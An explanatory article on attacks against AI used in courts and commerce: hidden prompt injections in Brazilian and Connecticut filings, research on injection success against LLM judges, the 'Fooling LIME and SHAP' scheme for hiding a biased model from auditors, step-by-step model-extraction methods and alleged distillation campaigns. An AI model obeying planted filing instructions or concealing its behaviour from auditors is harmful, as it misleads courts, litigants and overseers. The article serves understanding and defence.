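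A well-designed database program keeps commands and data apart, so a command typed into a name field is stored as text. Language models lack this separation and process instructions and documents in a single stream. Developers mark where a document begins and ends, but the markers are part of the same stream. They also train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, though a trained model may still not do so.

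White text is the simplest method of hiding instructions in a filing. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* also lists tiny type, text beyond the edge of the page, text underneath images, and instructions in the file's properties. Sagin, who heads the AI commission of the bar association in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso, suggests copying all the text into a plain text editor as a quick check. The editor shows white and tiny characters like any others, but it does not show the file's properties.

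### The labour court in Parauapebas

On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding white text in a petition. Their client had operated machines and tractors on a farm and was suing his former employer for overtime and other payments. The hidden text was an instruction for AI systems to respond to the petition superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other instructions they received.

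Brazil's labour courts use an AI assistant called Galileu to analyse filings and prepare drafts. According to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*, Galileu raised an alert and blocked the suspect text. The court then changed the font colour to read the text.

The judge concluded that the lawyers had meant to influence either the employer's AI system or the court's. The wording fits the employer's better, since the defendant contests a petition. According to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, the lawyers said in their defence that they had aimed the text at the response to the petition, which lawyers, not judges, write, and that they wanted to protect their client from AI. This may clear them of trying to influence the judge, but it amounts to admitting that they tried to weaken the other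 side's defence.

The attempt did not affect the outcome because the employer never responded to the claim. The court granted part of what the worker asked for.

The judge fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, or about R$84,250 (US$16,000), which they must pay jointly. The law allowed up to 20%, and the judge took into account that nobody had been harmed. Brazilian law normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers. According to Sagin, the judge reasoned that this protection did not apply because it exists so that lawyers can represent their clients independently, and sabotaging the court system is not representation. The judge did not punish the client, who had neither the knowledge nor the access to write the petition. He also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not any AI system read it.

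The Pará bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days, and they said they would appeal the fine. One of them later said she no longer worked with the other and had not seen the file before the judgment, according to Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*.

### The Bahia appeal and later Brazilian cases

In Bahia, the target was clearly the court. A motorcycle courier had lost a claim for overtime, and his lawyer filed an appeal dated 6 May 2026, six days before the Parauapebas judgment. Below the lawyer's details, the last page had an instruction in white text to grant every request in the appeal.

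The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the regional labour court that heard the appeal, described in its ruling how it found the text. Galileu warned of "anomalous imperative behaviour" and highlighted two words. Staff copied the page into Microsoft Word, where they found the rest of the sentence, and the court's IT department confirmed the finding.

The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the claim for litigating in bad faith and another R$30,000 for offending the dignity of justice. The judge who led the case wanted the client to share the fines, but her two colleagues outvoted her because he had taken no part. The court also reported the lawyer to the bar, the Federal Police and federal prosecutors, since the act might be a crime.

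The judges then ignored the hidden text and decided the appeal on the evidence. They rejected the testimony of the company's witness as biased and awarded the courier overtime. The appeal had a good chance of succeeding without the hidden text, which the courier's lawyer had taken a serious risk to include.

Other Brazilian courts have punished similar attempts. A judge in Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800, and an appeal judge refused to suspend the penalty, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). In Rondônia, the bar suspended a lawyer before the court had formally notified the bar of the case (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). Maia reported on 1 October in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026) that a Supreme Court justice had imposed a R$5,000 fine on a lawyer defending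 someone accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings.

### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

Matthew Elliott represented himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against New York Bariatric Group over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. On 24 July 2026 he filed a motion for default, which asks a court to rule against an opponent who has failed to do something the rules require. The motion contained instructions in tiny white text for any AI model reviewing it to agree with him and to reverse an earlier refusal by the court's clerk.

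According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone working for the court found the hidden text after noticing more white space than in Elliott's other filings. After the judge, Walter Spader, ordered him to explain himself, Elliott filed more documents with hidden text, which contained jokes and a link to a cartoon clip.

No AI system at the court could have followed the instructions, because Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review or decide filings. Spader had denied the motion after reading it on paper. But he pointed out that the other side's lawyers might use AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*. The only likely target was therefore an AI tool used by the defendant's lawyers, if they used one.

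Spader mainly compared the hidden instructions to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. He also relied on the duty of candour, which requires honesty with the court. Connecticut had adopted a rule on generative AI in June, but Zeller notes in *First U.S. Court Sanctions a Litigant for Hiding AI Instructions* that it covers only the accuracy of AI output. Spader found no American decision on the same conduct, so he cited the Parauapebas judgment. Like the Brazilian judge, he decided that the attempt was wrong even though it failed.

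Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" with two possible outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would find the text, or an AI system would process it and reveal that the court used AI. The first outcome did not happen, since a person found the text without AI. Elliott also did not mention that a model could follow the instruction and a reader could rely on its answer without anyone noticing, which would be the most harmful outcome.

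On 6 August the judge took away Elliott's right to file electronically but let the case continue. Elliott must now bring printed documents to the clerk's office. The law firm Alston & Bird expects this to prevent further injections. Elliott objected that if the court scanned a page with very pale grey text, software might read what a person had overlooked. He has a point about grey text, but pure white text would not appear on the printed page.

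### Why the known cases say little about the total

In all these cases, somebody found the hidden text. The small number of known cases could mean that a few people tried and were all caught, or that hundreds tried and nearly all went unnoticed, whether or not they succeeded. Courts cannot tell which is closer to the truth because they do not know how many attempts they miss.

Sagin thinks later audits would easily find old attempts, because Codex, a national store of Brazilian court records, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023. That may be optimistic, because plain text doesn't record the font colour that can hide an instruction. An auditor would have to go back to the original files or search for sentences that look like instructions, which is harder because ordinary filings are full of requests to the court.

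In *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual*, Ramos Neto, Pessoa and Albino treat a failure to detect hidden text as a possible breach of Brazil's rules on AI in courts.

### How often injected text changes a verdict

The court cases cannot show how well injections work, because in both countries the text was found before it affected a decision. Researchers have tested injections on models that do similar tasks, either grading answers or reviewing scientific papers.

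Janis Keuper's 2025 paper *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* studied 1,000 reviews, written by various language models, of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Very simple injections raised the rate of favourable verdicts to as much as 100%. But many of the models already recommended more than 95% of papers without any injection, so an attack could raise their rates only slightly. A court tool that tended to agree with whichever filing it read would be unreliable even without an attack.

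In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot tested five models on four judging tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination of conditions. The most effective attack succeeded 73.8% of the time. Smaller models were easier to manipulate. Attacks designed for one model worked on another roughly 50% to 63% of the time, so an attacker may not need to know which model a court uses. Maloyan and Namiot recommend comparing answers from several different models.

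The largest commercial models in that study, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In August 2026, 404 Media gave ChatGPT Elliott's motion and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked about the hidden text, replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single test of a weak motion that the judge had also denied, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would handle a close case.

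An injection can also harm a lawyer without changing a verdict. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor hid text disguised as a witness quotation in a document. According to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*, when they asked Vincent, an AI legal research assistant, to list the document's quotations, it reproduced the planted text, and a fake login page appeared that would have sent the lawyer's password to an attacker. The company behind Vincent fixed the flaw.

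### What comparing visible and extracted text achieves

In June 2026 Brazil's National Justice Council (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees most of the country's courts, recommended a set of defences in its *Nota Técnica n. 2635739*. The most specific is to separate the text a person can see from anything hidden or unusual before the model receives either. The council also recommended that staff keep a record of the suspect text, because it may be evidence, and tell the parties about it.

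One way to do this is to make an image of each page, have a program read the words in the image, and compare them with the words extracted from the file. Suppose the file contains 8,000 words and the program misses 100. If the missing words are scattered across the filing, they are probably reading errors. If 40 of them form a block at the bottom of the last page, someone should look at that page. Software should not reject every file with invisible text, though, because scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable.

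This comparison should catch most white text, tiny type and text outside the page, but it won't catch an instruction printed in ordinary black type deep in a long appendix that nobody reads. The Council published no measurements of how often any of its recommended defences work, and it warned that short tests can create false confidence.

The Council also recommends blocking certain outputs. A tool meant only to summarise filings does not need to produce the words "I grant the request", so a simple filter can block them. But a filter cannot detect a summary that sounds neutral but leaves out the other side's best argument. Requiring the model to give a page number for every claim helps staff check what is in the summary, though they would still have to read the filing to find what is missing.

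Some defences try to make the model less likely to follow instructions in documents. In 2024 Microsoft researchers described spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, for example by putting a special character between its words. In their tests it reduced successful injections from more than 50% of attempts to less than 2%. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a team led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini adapted attacks to spotlighting and 11 other defences, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting may still stop many real attempts, because a lawyer who copies a hidden sentence from the internet is less skilled than these researchers. It is much less reliable against someone who can practise on the same tool.

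### How people can manipulate risk scores

Some American courts consult a risk score when deciding whether to release a person before trial or how long to sentence them. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. COMPAS, one of the best-known systems, uses criminal records and a questionnaire to produce scores from 1 to 10. Such a tool may not contain a language model, in which case an attacker has to change the data, the formula or the way officials use the result.

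A defendant can lie on the questionnaire, for example about work, drugs or friends. Officials can check some of these answers but not all. The Public Safety Assessment, another widely used tool, avoids most of this problem because it requires no interview and relies on age, the current charge and court records. A defendant could still benefit by giving a false name with no criminal record.

Officials can manipulate a risk assessment without breaking into the software. Suppose a tool recommends release for anyone with up to four points, and each missed hearing adds one. A clerk could move a person from four points to five by entering two missed hearings instead of one, and the false entry would look like a typing error. The people who control the software can also change what it recommends. In 2018 Reuters reported that US immigration authorities had altered their risk assessment software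 so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone.

A vendor can build a bias into a risk score's formula and keep the formula secret. Eric Loomis could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his score because the company treated the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on his appeal and still allowed judges to use COMPAS scores, provided they received warnings about the scores' limits and did not let them determine the sentence.

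### A biased model that looks fair

A court or an auditor might use an explanation tool to find out which facts influenced a secret formula's output. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, work without access to the formula itself. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a person's record, runs them through the formula, and measures how the output changes. If changing the number of past convictions often changes the output, LIME reports that convictions matter.

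In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how a vendor could defeat both tools, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They used the fact that altered records often look unrealistic. A copy may combine a very young age with a long criminal history, for instance, which real records almost never do. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered ones, then combined two models:

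e(x) = f(x) if record x looks real, and ψ(x) if it looks altered

In the test with COMPAS data, f based its answer on the defendant's race alone. The other model, ψ, used a feature unrelated to crime, which the researchers had added, instead of race. The system therefore judged real defendants by race, while the explanation tool mostly received answers from ψ.

LIME's explanations ranked the irrelevant feature as most important and did not show that race mattered. The deception worked less well on SHAP, but race also became less prominent in its explanations. The experiment used records of people whom COMPAS had scored but did not examine the COMPAS formula, and it gives no evidence that the company behind COMPAS hid anything in this way.

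The trick only works if the auditor tests the model with altered records. A model that scores real people by race will produce very different scores for different races, and an auditor can compare those directly. The news organisation ProPublica made a similar comparison for COMPAS in 2016, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot be fair in both senses, so a gap like this is a reason to investigate but does not prove manipulation.

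### Which courts let AI draft or decide

The harm from a manipulated model depends on how much of the judge's work it does:

| Court or tribunal | Use of AI |
|---|---|
| Brazil's labour courts | Galileu analyses filings and prepares drafts |
| Brazil's Supreme Court | A system called Victor has sorted appeals by topic since 2018 |
| State courts in Mato Grosso, Brazil | LexIA loads the case file into a commercial language model |
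| Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, China | A system introduced in 2024 drafts judgments for judges to revise |
| Courts in England and Wales | Judges may use AI for summaries and administrative work, but official guidance advises against using it for legal research |
| Connecticut's courts | No AI reviews or decides filings |
| American Arbitration Association, a private body | AI drafts decisions in some construction disputes, and a human arbitrator reviews and signs them |

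None of these court systems lets AI make the final decision alone. In Brazil, a 2025 resolution of the National Justice Council allows AI only as an aid and makes the judge fully responsible. China's Supreme People's Court set a similar limit in 2022. That year, Estonia's justice ministry denied widespread reports that it was building a robot judge. The EU AI Act classifies AI tools that help judges decide cases as high-risk.

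Practice in a judge's office does not always match official policy. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later explained that members of their staff had used AI to help draft them. Hidden text in a filing could influence such a draft even if the court has no AI system of its own.

### What is at stake

A manipulated risk score can lead a criminal court to lock up someone it would otherwise have left free. Bail hearings are often short, and a person who stays in jail for a few days may lose a job before anyone rechecks the score. A wrongly detained person can't show that they would have come to the next hearing if the judge had released them. The hidden text in the Parauapebas and Bahia cases, by contrast, concerned money, which a later ruling can return.

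Courts have strong ways of correcting errors. The other side can read a filing, dispute it at a hearing and appeal the decision. Judges have to give reasons, so a ruling that ignores the main argument may stand out. These safeguards would probably catch a model that granted every request in an appeal.

They work less well against a skewed summary. The parties receive the filings and the judgment, but they usually don't see the notes that the judge's staff prepared. If a summary leaves out an argument, the judge may give sincere reasons for a decision without knowing about it. The losing side would notice that the judgment doesn't mention the argument, but overworked judges also leave out arguments, and nothing in the judgment would point to a hidden instruction.

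An appeal gives the losing side another chance to raise the argument, but the appeal court may use the same AI tool on the same file, which would expose the model to the hidden text again. Appeals correct this kind of error more reliably if at least one judge or staff member reads the original documents, or if the appeal court uses a different model and a different method of extracting the text.

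## Copying a model by querying it

People who copy a model want a great many correct answers from it, unlike a lawyer who hides text in a filing to make the court's model give a wrong one. Many developers sell black-box access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. Each answer reveals a little about the model's weights, and a few dozen can be enough to calculate every weight in a simple model. Nobody knows how to do that for a large language model, but a rival can train another model on its answers.

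### Solving for the weights of a small model

Logistic regression is one of the simplest kinds of trained model. A lender might use it to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The model multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Anyone who sees p can undo the squeezing:

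ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The attacker chose the inputs, so the only unknowns are the weights, one for each of the d inputs, and the constant. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them, provided that no equation is a combination of the others.

Suppose the lender's model has two inputs, income and debts, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker sends three queries:

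| Income | Debts | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6225 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9241 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3775 | −0.5 |

With both inputs at zero, the total equals the constant b, so b is 0.5. The second row gives w₁ + 0.5 = 2.5, so the weight for income is 2. The third gives w₂ + 0.5 = −0.5, so the weight for debts is −1. The attacker can now work out the model's answer for any customer without paying for another query. For an income of 0.8 and debts of 0.3, the total is 1.8 and the probability is 86%.

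Rounding the answers does little to prevent this. If the lender rounded its answers to 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, the attacker would calculate weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. The copy would give the same customer 85%, and further queries would reduce the error.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on models they had trained themselves. Copying a logistic regression that chose between two answers took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same answers as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, each copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features in each input, so copying a model trained on a million records takes no more queries than copying one trained on a thousand records with the same features.

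The team then copied models hosted by two commercial services, again using models in their own accounts. All four copies matched the originals on every test:

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records on income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
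| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a size is above 40, and each path through them ends in an answer. It has no weights to solve for, but the service also returned a confidence score. The score often differed from path to path, so Tramèr and colleagues could use it to recognise which path an input had taken. They changed one value in the input at a time and kept halving the range until they found the point where the path changed. If sizes run from 0 to 100, seven queries locate that point to within one unit. BigML let owners charge for each prediction, so a customer who needed more than 1,150 answers from the credit model had a financial reason to copy it.

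Small neural networks took more work to copy. One with 20 neurons in its middle layer had 2,225 unknown numbers. With 11,125 queries, five for each unknown, the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

An obvious defence is to return only the label, such as "repay" or "default", and not the probability. The attacker then has to search for inputs where the label changes, which lie on the boundary where the total is zero. For the simple two-answer models this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before. Another method needed fewer queries. It trained a copy on the labels, found the inputs where the copy's predictions were least certain, and queried the original on those. After an average of 827 queries, the copy gave the same label as the original on more than 99% of inputs. Hiding the probabilities therefore made theft slower but still easy, and it withheld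 information that honest customers may need, such as whether a loan decision was close.

### The last layer of a language model

These methods do not scale to large language models. At five queries per weight, a model with 13 billion weights would need 65 billion queries, and even then the equations would be far too complex to solve. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered only one layer, from models that OpenAI was selling at the time, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

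A language model processes a text through many layers and ends up with a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector g by a table of weights W to produce one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

z = W · g

A final step turns the scores z into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Some versions of the LLaMA model, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. Those 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores, so the scores can't vary freely.

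An attacker can find the size of a model's hidden vector by comparing the scores it produces for different prompts. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. One prompt produces the scores (1, 0, 1, 2) and another produces (0, 1, 1, −1). A third produces (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first list plus twice the second. Every other list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker concludes that the hidden vector has two numbers.

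In matrix terms, the attacker places the score lists from n prompts side by side in a table Q. Since Q = W · H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors, the rank of Q (the number of columns that are not mixtures of others) can't exceed h. Once n is larger than h, the rank normally equals h. Rounding hides exact mixtures, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and gives each a strength. The strengths drop sharply after the h-th pattern, because the rest are only rounding errors. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the drop came within one place of the 2,048th pattern. For GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 dimensions instead of 768, and the researchers then discovered that the model used only 757.

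The same calculation gives the layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The decomposition is Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ, and U · Σ equals W · G, where G is a table with h rows and h columns. The attacker cannot work out G from the scores, because a model with weights W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · g would produce the same scores.

Commercial APIs did not show all the scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a bias to the score of chosen tokens, for example to make a word more likely. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token R that was likeliest anyway. The difference between two log-probabilities y then gives the difference between the original scores:

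zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

If the bias is 10 and the API returns −0.13 for token i and −2.13 for R, token i originally scored 8 below R. Repeating this for the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens per query, gives a full list of scores for one prompt.

OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed that the sizes were correct. The researchers extracted the whole layer only from the two oldest models, and estimated the cost for the others:

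| OpenAI model | Numbers in the hidden vector | Cost of finding that number | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

A thief can't run a model with only its last layer. The size of the hidden vector is a clue to the size of the whole model, which developers often keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the earlier layers. Their result mattered because many people had assumed that a commercial language model would leak no weights at all.

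After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper describes several such defenses. A provider can stop customers from combining the bias setting with log-probabilities in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing the bias setting would be safer, but some customers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed format. A provider can also add random noise to the scores, though this somewhat lowers the quality of the output, or add fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks larger than it is.

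### Distillation

A competitor usually wants a model that writes code or answers legal questions as well as the original, and has little interest in the exact weights. It can get closer to this without solving any equations by using distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model.

In the form that *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from correct labels. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much of the teacher's uncertainty the student sees. The probability of answer i is:

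pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zₖ/T)

Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a dog and gives these scores:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Probability at T = 4 | 55% | 33% | 12% |

The label tells the student only that the picture shows a dog. The teacher's probabilities also show that it looks much more like a wolf than like a car, and a higher temperature makes this easier to learn. The student's loss combines both sources, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) sets out:

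L = (1 − λ) · L(label) + λ · L(teacher), where L(teacher) = −Σ pₖ · ln qₖ

Here p is the teacher's probabilities, q is the student's at the same temperature, and λ is the weight the developer gives to the teacher. A student that copies the teacher's bottom row exactly has a teacher loss of about 0.95, while one that swaps the figures for wolf and car has a teacher loss of about 1.16. Both students give "dog" the same probability, so their label loss is the same, and only the teacher's probabilities correct the second student's mistake.

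Customers of a commercial language model mostly receive text instead of full probabilities. An imitator can still train the student to predict each token of an answer from the tokens before it. The student learns less from each token this way, so the imitator needs more answers or more informative ones. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, is especially valuable. For a maths problem, a page of working gives the student hundreds of tokens to imitate and shows the method, rather than just the final number.

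### What passes to the copy

Someone who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, whereas a distilled student learns mainly from the questions its maker asked. If those were all about programming, the student may get much better at programming without learning any more law. Its maker also needs a model to start from and the computers to train it. Carlini and colleagues draw a similar distinction between accuracy, which means performing as well as the original on some kind of task, and fidelity, which means giving the same output on every input. The solved logistic regressions had both, while distillation mostly aims at accuracy.

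Sources disagree about how much of a leading language model's ability the student model acquires. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American originals but are cheaper to sell. According to the summary in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the US government later argued that distillation delivers most of the gain while skipping the most expensive research.

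Measuring the teacher's contribution directly would require comparing two versions of the same student, one trained with the teacher's answers and one without. Only the company that trained the student can run that comparison. An outsider who finds that the student scores nearly as well as the teacher still can't tell how much of the score came from the teacher and how much from the company's own work.

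### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, in breach of the company's terms of service and regional restrictions.

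According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, mostly on programming and the use of software tools, and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Its requests focused on reasoning, so each may have been more useful for training than an ordinary exchange.

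In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

Over those 45 days, the campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 a day per account. Many people who use a chatbot at work send that many. Usage may have varied widely between accounts, but with an average that low, a simple daily limit would not have stopped the campaign, and a provider has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together.

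### Advisory AA26-251A

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A, that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The targets were Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. SecureWorld and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* give these details of the allegations:

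| Company | Alleged period | Main targets | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, tasks that use software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Programming and mathematics for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and automated office tasks for its Qwen models |
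| MiniMax | Not given | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and training data for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 | Reasoning and programming for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chains of thought |

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development. They also dispute DeepSeek's claim that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek allegedly obtained by distillation.

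Anthropic and the other developers restrict access from China, so a company there needs another way to reach their models. The advisory describes a grey market of proxies known as transfer stations, which resell access to American models for a fraction of the official price. One likely reason for the low price is that a premium subscription has a fixed monthly fee, so a reseller who shares it among many users pays much less for each answer. Other sellers may use stolen accounts.

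As the agencies describe it, a well-organised campaign works roughly like this:

1. Staff write or generate questions about a skill they want the student to learn.
2. A central routing system chooses the cheapest available path for each question. It may be the developer's own API, a cloud company that hosts the model, a reseller or a pool of subscriptions.
3. Software strips out information that could identify the sender.
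4. If a provider blocks one path, the system switches to another automatically.
5. A quality check looks for answers that the provider may have deliberately made worse.
6. The remaining answers become training data.

StepFun allegedly spread the work evenly across pools of employees' accounts. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests its system was ready in advance. According to SecureWorld, MiniMax also used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

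### Replies from China and criticism in the United States

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the complaints about distillation a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China's AI had developed through self-reliance and that the United States should stop making unfounded accusations, according to Lyngaas's CNN report, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Neither reply addressed the specific accounts or models the agencies had described.

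Critics in the United States object mainly to the word "theft". Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and researchers often distil other people's. After the February accusations, Fortune (2026) asked where improper extraction ends and standard industry practice begins. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its use on this scale, against the terms of service and through disguised accounts.

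The accusers also trained their models on other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations who say the companies used their work illegally. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* says OpenAI told the British Parliament that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. This is a fair reason to doubt that the companies object on principle to learning from others without permission, but it has no bearing on whether the distillation campaigns took place.

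People also disagree about how much harm distillation does. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models lack safeguards against dangerous uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that he would rather people did not distil from OpenAI, but that it was not among his ten biggest worries. A distilled model's safeguards depend largely on what its developer trains it to do. It could learn refusals from the original model's answers, but a developer who wants only useful answers would probably remove the refusals before training.

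### What outsiders can verify

The most important evidence is in the providers' records of who sent which requests, and outsiders can't inspect them. Anthropic can count exchanges on accounts it considers fraudulent, but it needs further clues, such as shared payment details or network addresses, to link those accounts to a particular company. Even a correct link would show only that the company collected the answers, not that it trained a model on them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

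The advisory lends the claims some support, since three government agencies endorsed them. But the agencies cite the industry's own disclosures about proxy networks, so part of their evidence may come from the same companies. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than some headlines suggest, and SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

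According to SecureWorld, DeepSeek's campaign supplied training data for V3 and R1, and its targets included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But DeepSeek published the first versions of V3 and R1 in December 2024 and January 2025, months before either of those American models came out, so their answers could have helped train only later versions. The dates do not rule out that DeepSeek used answers from American models from the start, because GPT-4 was already available, but the long list of targets is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, the model that made it famous.

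The criticism of the $5.6 million figure is similarly limited. Including the cost of data is reasonable when comparing what two models cost to develop, but the agencies gave no estimate of it, so readers can't tell whether it would change the total by 5% or by a factor of five.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Providers can look for accounts that don't seem to be used by a person. CyberInsider lists signs the agencies recommend watching for, including a consumer subscription with as much traffic as a large business, a new account that reaches its limit immediately, activity around the clock, and one account used from many network addresses. Each sign also fits some honest customers. A small company may automate its work overnight, and a researcher may send thousands of similar questions to test a model's safety.

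Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations, as with the gun alarms in schools. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to a distillation campaign. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would flag 22,500 campaign accounts and 49,875 legitimate ones. More than two thirds of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. Combining several signs and comparing accounts with each other both help, but a campaign that spreads its requests among several providers may look small to each of them. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they see. SecureWorld points out that the advisory does not settle who would organise this or how the law would protect companies that took part.

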